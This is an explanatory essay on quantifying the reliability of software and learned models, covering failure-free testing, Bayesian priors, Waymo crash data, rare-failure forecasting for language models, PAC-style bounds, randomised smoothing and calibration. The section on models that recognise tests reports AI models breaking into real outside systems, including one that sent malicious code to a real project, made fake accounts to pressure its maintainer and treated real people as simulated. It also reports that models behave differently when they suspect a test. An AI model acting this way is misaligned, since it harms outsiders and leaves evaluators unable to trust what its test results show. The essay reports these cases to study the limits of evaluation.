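If exactly one test fails, 99 percent confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 6,600 tests instead of 4,600. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the number becomes astronomical if any tests fail, which is an exaggeration for modest targets like this one. The bigger problem is that engineers will want to fix the fault, and the tests were run on the unfixed program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the assessor has to run the new version for a long time before trusting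 it even as much as the old one.

### One in a billion

For a system in continuous use, the assessor counts hours. If it fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, it survives $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose that she considers every rate equally plausible beforehand and then watches the system run for $t_0$ hours without failure. Her belief about $\lambda$ becomes the curve $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the chance of another $t$ hours without failure is

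$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, this is one half. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a thousand hours without failure gives only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, she would have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years (Bloomfield and Rushby say around 115,000). Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. For a 99 percent chance of surviving the next billion hours, she would need 99 billion hours of testing without failure.

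Littlewood and Strigini accept that the right way to represent ignorance is debatable, but they say that settling the question would not remove a gap of several orders of magnitude. A strong starting belief would, but then the conclusion would rest almost entirely on that belief. In their example, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand has to more or less believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

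Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and each remaining fault takes longer to find and matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

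### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor who has examined a system's design has some grounds for judging its reliability before testing begins. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, she uses the beliefs she is willing to state and assumes the worst about everything else. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 0.0005 and states no other beliefs about it.

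1. Before testing, the worst case puts 99 percent of her belief at 0.0005 and 1 percent at a system that always fails. The bound on her chance of failure is 0.0105.
2. The system then handles $n$ demands without failing. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies the weight on each possible pfd $p$ by $(1-p)^n$, the chance that such a system would have produced this record, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
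3. This eliminates the system that always fails. The most damaging place for her 1 percent of doubt is now an intermediate value $z$, high enough to do harm but low enough for the system to have passed the tests by luck.
4. Let $x$ be her doubt and $y$ the limit she claimed. Before rescaling, the weight on $y$ is now $A = (1-x)(1-y)^n$ and the weight on $z$ is $B = x(1-z)^n$. The chance of failure on the next demand is their weighted average,

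$$\frac{A\,y + B\,z}{A + B},$$

and the bound is the largest value that this takes for any $z$.

After 50 failure-free demands, the worst $z$ is about 0.02, a system that fails one time in 50. The bound is 0.00057, about 18 times lower than before. Without the prior belief, 50 passes would give her 99 percent confidence only that the pfd is below about 9 percent.

More testing helps less and less, because the bound approaches 0.0005 but never goes below it, however many demands the system handles without failing. In the worst case, all of her 99 percent probability sits at exactly 0.0005, and nothing she has said rules this out. To get a lower bound, she has to say something about her beliefs below 0.0005. She could give her confidence in a second, smaller pfd, but experts judge such extremes badly. Bishop and colleagues prefer that she give some probability to the system being perfect, with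 a pfd of exactly zero. The table shows the bounds for a claimed limit of 0.0005.

| Failure-free demands | 90% confident | 99% confident | 99% confident, including 50% that it is perfect | 99% confident, including 90% that it is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 | 0.00040 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| 100 | 0.00089 | 0.00054 | 0.00028 | 0.00008 |
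| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 |

Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable believing that a system is perfect than that it has a tiny probability of failure on demand (pfd), even though the first belief may sound bolder. Their reason is that someone can look at a simple design with some formal verification behind it and reasonably think the designers got it completely right. It is much harder to say why a system too complicated to be perfect should fail only once in ten million demands.

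Bloomfield and Rushby use this reasoning to explain how anyone can justify aviation's targets. If an assessor is 95 percent confident that conventional assurance has left no faults, then after $n$ hours without failure, the system has at least a 96 percent chance of surviving another $10n$ hours, compared with one in 11 for an assessor who starts from ignorance. Almost all of this confidence comes from the prior. Even before any testing, someone who is 95 percent sure that a system has no faults gives it at least a 95 percent chance of surviving for any length of time.

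They combine this with what they call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type doesn't need evidence for a billion hours of flight on its first day. If the first year will involve 100,000 hours of flight, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and that year's experience then supports the next. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping that relies on tests and accumulated experience alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it where there is justified prior confidence. Bootstrapping still exposes early users to more risk than later ones.

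### Could a learned model be perfect?

A perfect system never fails, so a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, and later successes cannot raise it. Most learned models have already failed. An image classifier that scores 99.9 percent on its test set, for example, has got one picture in 1,000 wrong. Retraining produces a different program, so the old failures don't prove that the new one is imperfect, but if every earlier version made mistakes, there is little reason to expect the new one to be perfect.

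Language models pose a further problem because they usually choose each word at random from a weighted list. A reassuring answer may be only the most probable one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of them. For the best of the five models, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

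However, perfection depends on how failure is defined, and the assessor can choose a narrower definition. A network that sometimes misreads road signs is not a perfect sign reader. But if a separate device limits the car's speed, the claim that the car never exceeds that limit may still be true, however many signs the network misreads. A small network with few possible inputs is another candidate for perfection, because engineers could test every input. Bishop and colleagues accept that exhaustive testing can remove doubt completely, though they think such cases are very rare.

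She needs a separate reason to believe the narrower claim. She can't rely on the fact that a failure of this kind has never happened, because the calculation already uses that record and she would be counting it twice. The design provides the reason for conventional software, but for a learned model it would have to come from something like a proof about the network or a guard around it. Without such a reason, she has to return to the table's columns with no belief in perfection, and she may struggle to justify even the 90 percent at the head of the first.

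### What the tests have to be like

All these calculations assume that testers select inputs with the same probabilities as real use. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system "randomly" is not enough. Testers need an accurate operational profile, a way of sampling from it and a test rig that reproduces the real environment. Suppose 1 percent of real demands are of a kind that never appears in the tests. The system might fail on all of them, so the assessor can't claim a pfd below 0.01, even after 4.6 million tests. For a language model the profile is especially hard to determine, since some users actively look for inputs that make it fail. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a request with no intent to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

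Testing also requires a judge, human or automated, that can recognise failures. A judge that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of tests required. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, passed tests provide no evidence that the model avoids it. A wrong answer from a reactor protection system is fairly easy to identify, but whether a paragraph of advice is harmful can be a matter of opinion, and there may be millions of paragraphs to check. Researchers therefore often use another learned model as the judge, as Angell and colleagues did, and its error rate adds to the uncertainty in the results.

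Failures can also go unnoticed because nobody looked in the right place. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth. The company missed this incident even though it was looking for dramatic events in its own files. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

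The last assumption is that the system and its surroundings stay as they were during the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby list several ways this can fail even in conventional systems, including software updates, new security threats and data that builds up over time. Developers of learned models replace them often, and retraining can alter every weight at once. Strictly, the old model's test record does not carry over to the new one. An assessor might argue that a small amount of retraining leaves most behaviour unchanged, but that claim needs its own evidence.

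### Driving

Self-driving cars show how much an assessor can learn from real use. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The US rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the $3/p$ rule, 95 percent confidence requires about 275 million miles without a death. At the time, no company's self-driving cars had driven close to that distance.

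Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has now nearly driven it. Its cars had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Reduction | Implied number for Waymo |
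|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 841 | 82% | about 185 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 357 | 82% | about 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 55 | 95% | about 3 |

The evidence on injuries is strong. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes of the most serious kind, and Waymo had about three. If the human figure is right, chance could hardly explain the difference, and we can be 95 percent confident that the true reduction is more than 85 percent.

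The last row combines deaths with serious injuries, and deaths alone are too rare to support much of a conclusion. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of their threshold, and a single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Meeting the threshold would show only that Waymo's cars are no deadlier than human drivers. If the public expects them to be 100 times safer, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it may, they would have to drive 27.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need well over a century to drive that far.

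A car that avoids 95 percent of serious crashes probably avoids many fatal ones too. But inferring the death rate from injuries assumes that the rare crashes that kill people resemble the more common ones that injure them. A fault that appears only in some unusual situation could add deaths while barely affecting the injury count.

The other assumptions need checking too. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo draws its human benchmark from surface streets, whereas the national death rate includes motorways and country roads. Waymo has also revised its software many times over those 271 million miles, so the record covers a series of related programs in particular places. Whether it applies to next year's version in a new city has to be argued separately.

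### Failures too rare to see in a test set

People use the most popular language models billions of times a day. If a model fails once in a million uses, a billion daily uses produce 1,000 failures a day. Demonstrating a failure rate that low with 99 percent confidence takes 4.6 million tests without a failure, but safety test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of questions. If a model passes a test of 1,000 questions, we can be 99 percent confident only that it fails no more than 4.6 million times in a billion daily uses.

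In one respect these models are easier to test than aircraft, because they can accumulate a billion uses in a day, while a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. But those uses come from the public after release, and somebody still has to judge the answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures before release. Their idea is to get more out of each test than a pass or a fail. Two requests may both produce a refusal, although the model has a one in 100 chance of complying with the first and a one in a billion chance with the second. The researchers measure this probability, $p$, for every request in a small test set and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. They then use a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events.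 For many kinds of data, the proportion $S(\psi)$ of requests that score above $\psi$ eventually follows

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

which is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives a forecast for the worst request among $n$.

The researchers tested this method on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low in 72 percent, because a curve that describes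 ordinary requests well can be badly wrong about extreme ones.

The forecast is useful as a warning because it can flag a danger that no test has yet produced, but it is much weaker as a bound. An assessor who claimed that the worst request would be no worse than the forecast would have been wrong about a third of the time, and there is no proof that the straight line continues beyond the data. The largest deployments in the study were only 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas going from 1,000 questions to a billion uses is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so they did not examine what happens when users start asking for different things.

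Measuring very small probabilities is itself expensive, and Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, draw answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one hundredth. In general, with $k$ answers $x_i$,

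$$\text{estimated probability} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the answer under the original and unsafe versions, and $h$ is 1 if the judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain repetition. The method works well if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has some other way of failing that the altered one rarely shows, a practical number of samples may miss it.

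*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model itself to make its rare failures easier to forecast.

### When the model recognises the test

A reactor's protection system cannot tell a simulated emergency from a real one if the sensor readings are the same, but a language model may be able to tell a test from real use, because tests often contain clues such as an artificial scenario or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave. If the model behaves differently when it detects these clues, the tests do not show how it behaves in real use, however many are run.

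This became a practical concern in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated.

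The institute summarised its follow-up that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how they gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Among Anthropic's newer models, the rates were 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

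This looks like rapid improvement, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment, because the models may have become better at spotting the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

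Even without this problem, 100 scenarios without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If the model recognised 90 of the scenarios as tests, only the other ten would be evidence about real use, and the limit would rise to 26 percent. An assessor also can't easily tell which ten those are. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was a test of alignment 45 percent of the time, far more often than its reasoning during the task had suggested.

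Recognition can also bias results in the other direction, because a model that thinks its target is fake may attack when it would otherwise hold back. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32 percent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such failures as important evidence. After all, Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while calling him simulated.

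Asking a model what it would do is not enough, because its answer may not match its behaviour. The researchers replayed the original incident, without internet access, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked every time they let it carry on with the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The same problem could affect the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who tested for power-seeking and similar behaviour with multiple-choice questions and caution that the answers might not reflect what a model does in more open-ended settings.

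## What does a statistical guarantee about a learned model promise?

The rule that 4,603 straight passes support a failure rate below one in 1,000 is already a guarantee, because it is a theorem that holds under listed assumptions. Statisticians have proved many others about learned models. Some need no separate test set, and some cover every input in a small region. Most come with a percentage and a confidence level, so they look more alike than they are. To find out what one of them is worth, an assessor can ask three things:

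1. What is random? "99 percent confidence" has to refer to chance in something. It could be the choice of test questions, the choice of training data, or noise that the assessor adds herself.
2. What does the guarantee hold "for all" of? A bound that holds for all models of some kind is very different from one that holds for all inputs.
3. What does it assume about future data?

### A test set that the model has never seen

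Developers usually set some examples aside during training and use them only to measure the finished model. Suppose a classifier answers all 10,000 of these held-out questions correctly. A standard bound on its true error rate is Hoeffding's inequality, which Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give in this form:

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

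$R(h)$ is the true error rate of the model $h$, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error rate on the $n$ test questions, and $\delta$ is the chance that those questions were misleading. If the model makes no errors on 10,000 questions, its true error rate is below about 1.5 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

Solving $(1-p)^n = \delta$, as in the count of straight passes, gives an exact binomial bound of about 0.05 percent for the same result, some 33 times lower than Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as a model that is wrong half the time would show, but the results of a model that is nearly always right vary much less. If the classifier had got 200 questions wrong, Hoeffding's bound would be 3.5 percent and the exact bound 2.35 percent. The choice of formula therefore matters most when there are few or no errors, as safety claims require.

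In both bounds, the randomness comes from the draw of test questions. The bounds hold for any model and any source of questions, but they limit only an average over inputs and do not guarantee a right answer on any particular input. They also assume that future questions are drawn independently from the same source.

Reducing the doubt $\delta$ from one in a hundred (99 percent confidence) to one in a million only raises the exact bound from 0.046 to 0.14 percent. The doubt $\delta$ does not include uncertainty about the assumptions, and more questions from the same source do not reduce that uncertainty.

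One assumption is that the developer chooses the model without looking at the test results. Suppose instead that she trains 100 versions, each with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, tests them all on the same 10,000 questions and releases one that makes no mistakes. Each version has a 0.7 percent chance of a perfect score. If their errors are independent, there is nearly an even chance that at least one gets it. She will then claim with "99 percent confidence" that its error rate is below 0.046 percent, when it is actually 0.05 percent. Because she used the questions to pick the model, they are no longer a random sample for testing it, so Hoeffding's inequality fails too.

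If she knows there were 100 versions, she can correct for it by giving each one a hundredth of the allowed chance that the bound is wrong, which doubles the bound to 0.092 percent. But if she used the test mistakes to guide further training, she has to count every version she might have produced had the results been different, and nobody knows that number. At the extreme, a model could memorise all 10,000 answers and score perfectly without being able to answer anything else.

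### Bounds from the training data

Training data are like a test set that someone has reused millions of times. To get a guarantee from such data, statisticians prove one that covers every model that training could have selected. The result is a *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every model $h$ in some class $H$ satisfies

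$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \varepsilon.$$

"Probably" refers to $1-\delta$ and "approximately" to $\varepsilon$. The simplest version extends the correction for 100 versions to all the models in the class:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This works well for small classes. But a network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. With 60,000 training images, $\varepsilon$ is about 13.6, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1,360 percent. Statisticians call such a bound *vacuous* because it rules out nothing.

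Better measures of a class than the number of models in it, such as the VC dimension (the largest number of examples that its models can label in every possible way), don't help much here. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) recall in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that a large network can fit training data perfectly even when the labels are random, essentially by memorising them. A class that flexible also contains networks that fit the correct labels perfectly and are wrong almost everywhere else. A guarantee for every network in the class has to cover those too, so $\varepsilon$ can't be small.

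*PAC-Bayes* bounds avoid this by dividing the doubt unequally. Before seeing the data, the statistician gives each network $h$ a share $P(h)$, with larger shares for simpler networks, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$. File compression provides a natural way to set the shares. If $h$ compresses to a file of $L$ bits, its share is $2^{-L}$, and

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

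The number of weights no longer appears in the bound. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), recent bounds of this kind can become tighter as networks grow, because larger networks can tend more strongly towards compressible solutions.

Lamb and colleagues applied the method to AI judges that assess whether another model's answer is safe. They started from existing judges and trained only an *adaptor*, a set of extra numbers that modifies the original weights. Because the original weights were fixed beforehand, only the adaptor counts towards $L$. The table compares a standard adaptor (LoRA) with their most compressed one (LoRA-GT) for five judges and about 300,000 labelled examples.

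| Adaptor | Size of description | Error rate on new examples | Certified limit, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.8 to 28 million bits | 14.0 to 14.6% | 100% |
| LoRA-GT | Under 1,000 bits | 16.2 to 21.3% | 16.9 to 22.6% |

The simple formula shows why size matters so much. An 80-bit description adds about one percentage point to the training error, and a million-bit description adds more than 100. (Lamb and colleagues use a tighter formula.)

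The certified limits are close to the true error rates, a considerable achievement for theory. But a judge with a limit of 16.9 percent may still get about one answer in six wrong. No valid bound can be lower than the error rate, and the compressed judges make more mistakes than the standard ones. A developer who held out a tenth of the examples could probably use Hoeffding's inequality to certify a standard judge at about 15 percent, lower than every limit in the table. Bounds from training data are most useful when labelled examples are scarce. On the two smallest collections Lamb and colleagues tried, with 792 and 1,344 examples, held-out bounds became tighter than those from training data only once about 10 percent of the data was held out for testing.

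The probability in a PAC bound is over the random draw of training data, and the bound holds for all models in the class being considered. It limits only each model's average error on future data from the same source as the training data, not its error on every input. The original judge must also not have been trained on the examples used in the certificate, which is hard to rule out for public datasets if the judge's makers don't disclose their training data.

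### How far the bounds reach for language models

Language models have billions of weights, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for them by severely compressing the models. It had to treat each training document as a single example, because the words within a document depend on one another. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) instead counted *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. There are far more tokens than documents, so milder compression was enough, and the bounds covered models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice.

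These bounds concern the model's *loss*, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, work through a typical case with 20 training tokens per weight, three bits per weight after compression and a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}000$ tokens. Their bound is

$$R \le \hat{R} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + g.$$

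$C$ is the compressed size per training token, here roughly 1/9. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $g$ is the accuracy lost in compression. The four added terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which total 1.8. Adding the training loss of 2 gives a guaranteed loss of 3.8. On the training text, the model gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, as a geometric average. The guaranteed probability is about 1 in 45, and blind guessing would give 1 in 50,000.

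Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) get tighter bounds in *Requential Coding* by compressing a model into a record of how to retrain it. A student model generates candidates for its own training text, a teacher trained on real data selects among them, and the code stores only the selections. The student's predictions already mostly match the teacher's, so this takes only around one bit per weight. In the formula above, using one bit instead of three would cut the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7. These bounds are the tightest yet for models with a billion weights and improve as the models grow, but they apply to the student, not the teacher.

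Less is random in these guarantees than it first appears. Finzi and colleagues hold the training passages fixed and imagine redrawing only the token that follows each one. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands how to extend this to whole new texts, and that the quality of what a model writes may matter more than its loss. A low loss also doesn't make answers safe, because a model that predicts internet text well will predict dangerous instructions well too.

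### Can such bounds explain why networks work?

Most bounds from training data rest on *uniform convergence*, which means that for nearly all training sets, the training error is close to the true error for every model in the class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter doubted that uniform convergence could explain the success of large networks. They trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits and varied the number of examples, $m$. The error on new digits fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but two well-known bounds on it grew as $m^{0.68}$, so the guarantees became weaker with more data, at least when training used one example at a time.

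They then constructed a case in which uniform convergence provably fails. Each input has a short informative part and a long string of random noise. A simple classifier adds the contributions of the two parts, and its answer is right when the total is positive. The informative part always contributes 4. Training also leaves a residue of the training examples' noise in the classifier, which makes the noise part contribute about 32 on a training example and almost nothing on a new input. The classifier is therefore right on both. But if the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example, the noise part contributes about −32 and the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong.

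Reversing the noise in a training set produces another training set that is equally probable. Uniform convergence would require the classifier's error on the reversed set to be close to its true error, but its error on that set is 100 percent and its true error is almost zero. Reversed sets are not rare, because every training set is the reverse of another. The gap remains even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of which do well on new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network that had learned to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions.

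Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the theory can be applied to a stand-in. If $Q$ is a simpler model that behaves much like the learned model $h$, then on average

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) = [R(h) - R(Q)] + [R(Q) - \hat{R}(Q)] + [\hat{R}(Q) - \hat{R}(h)].$$

Only the middle bracket needs uniform convergence. In an example based on Nagarajan and Kolter's, discarding a few bits of information from the classifier was enough to produce a suitable $Q$. Negrea and colleagues accept that the original classifier belongs to no class with a tight uniform bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had noted that deleting the noise weights gives their classifier a good bound, but they did not think this fully explained why the original works.

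An assessor does not have to settle the two sides' disagreement about what counts as an explanation. She can deploy the simplified model itself, as Lamb and colleagues intend with their compressed judges, and the bound then applies to the model people use. She also needs only one direction of the bound, that the true error is not much *higher* than the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter's proof concerns two-sided bounds, and they say it would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, although they know of no easy way to make the existing tools one-sided.

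*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves a more general limit. If a model has far more weights than training examples, no bound computed only from the training data and the learned model can be close to the true error for every training method and every source of data. A held-out test avoids this limit because it uses new data.

### Randomised smoothing

All these bounds average over inputs, so they are no help to someone who wants to know whether an attacker could change the answer for one particular image. *Randomised smoothing*, which *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, lists among the methods for certifying robustness, gives a guarantee about a single input and everything near it:

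1. Make $n$ copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a bell curve of width $\sigma$.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count its answers. The *smoothed classifier* is defined as giving whichever answer the network gives most often under such noise.
3. Use the exact binomial bound to find a lower limit $p$ on the probability of the most common answer.
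4. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives that same answer for every image within the *certified radius*

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction $p$ of the area below it. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

The formula comes from working out how far a change to the image can lower the probability of the common answer. Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves all its noisy copies by $d$. In the worst case, the network gives the common answer only on one side of a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the image straight towards the other side. The probability of the common answer then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d = r$.

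If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then at 99.9 percent confidence $p$ is 0.99993 and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$, the largest that 100,000 samples can certify. A million samples with the same answer would raise it only to about $4.3\sigma$, and reaching $6\sigma$ would take 7 billion. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, the maximum radius is 0.95. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could make a change of that size by turning a single pixel from black to nearly white, or by changing every pixel by about one of the 255 steps of brightness. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, so the copies stop getting the same answer.

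The certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that always answers "no pedestrian" gives 100,000 identical answers for every image, so it gets the largest possible radius even on images full of pedestrians.

Here the random element is noise that the assessor adds herself, so she knows its distribution exactly. The guarantee holds for all inputs within the radius, including any an attacker chooses. It requires no assumption about where future images come from, but each new image needs its own certificate, and at 99.9 percent confidence up to one certificate in 1,000 may be false. A formal proof can sometimes establish the same kind of stability without sampling.

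### When the data change

Average-case guarantees are much more exposed to change. Suppose that a road-sign reader is wrong on every foggy picture and right on all others, and that one test picture in 10,000 is foggy. Its true error rate is 0.01 percent, and it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without an error. If it does, the assessor will correctly conclude that the rate is below 0.05 percent. If the manufacturer then sells the car on a coast where one picture in five is foggy, the error rate there will be 20 percent. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only pictures from the original source, where the error rate is still 0.01 percent. A PAC bound would have the same limitation, as would conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one.

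Some bounds do allow for distribution shift. If no kind of input becomes more than $w$ times as common as before, then

$$R_{\text{new}} \le w\,R_{\text{old}}.$$

Fog has become 2,000 times as common, so the assessor's limit of 0.046 percent becomes 92 percent. She can instead add the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any one kind of input. For fog, the difference is 20 percentage points, so the limit is just over 20 percent, which is almost exactly right. Both methods assume that the correct answer to each picture stays the same. They also need a limit on how much the inputs will change, which the old test pictures can't provide. If the assessor knows that fog is the problem, she can look up how often it occurs, but she can't do this for shifts that nobody has thought of, which are more worrying.

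Other bounds use unlabelled pictures from the new place to estimate the change. They assume that a single model could do well in both places, and she would need labelled pictures from the new place to check that. If she had enough of them, she could run a new held-out test instead.

Lamb and colleagues' certificates for the AI judges do not cover shift, which includes any change to the monitored model, its settings, its standing instructions or the mix of requests. A developer who updates the monitored model therefore has to certify the judge again, even if the judge has not changed. Users can also cause a shift by changing the mix of requests. The certificate can cover hostile requests if the data included them, but only in the proportions in which they appeared there. An attacker who finds one request that the judge gets wrong can send it repeatedly, and the judge's error rate on those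 requests is 100 percent.

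## Can a model's own uncertainty estimates supply the bound?

A limit on the average error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. Many learned models attach a number to each answer, such as "pedestrian, 98 percent". If that number were reliable, a car could slow down whenever the number was low. Engineers call it the model's *confidence*, which is also the word for the probability an assessor gives to a safety claim.

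A network's 98 percent confidence is computed from its weights and applies to one picture, whereas an assessor's 98 percent confidence applies to a claim about the network, for example that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, and depends on all the evidence she has. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls doubt about the safety argument "assurance uncertainty" to distinguish it from uncertainty in a prediction, and warns that a model's number may not show how likely its answer is to be correct. It is safer to call that number a *stated probability* and treat it as another program output, which becomes evidence for a safety claim only after someone has checked it against the facts.

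### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated probability} = s) = s.$$

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a model that detects retinal disease from eye scans. If the model is calibrated, half of the scans it gives a 50 percent chance of disease show disease, as do 80 percent of those it gives an 80 percent chance. A doctor would order different tests for a patient with a 30 percent chance of disease than for one with a 0.1 percent chance, but a yes-or-no classifier would label both healthy.

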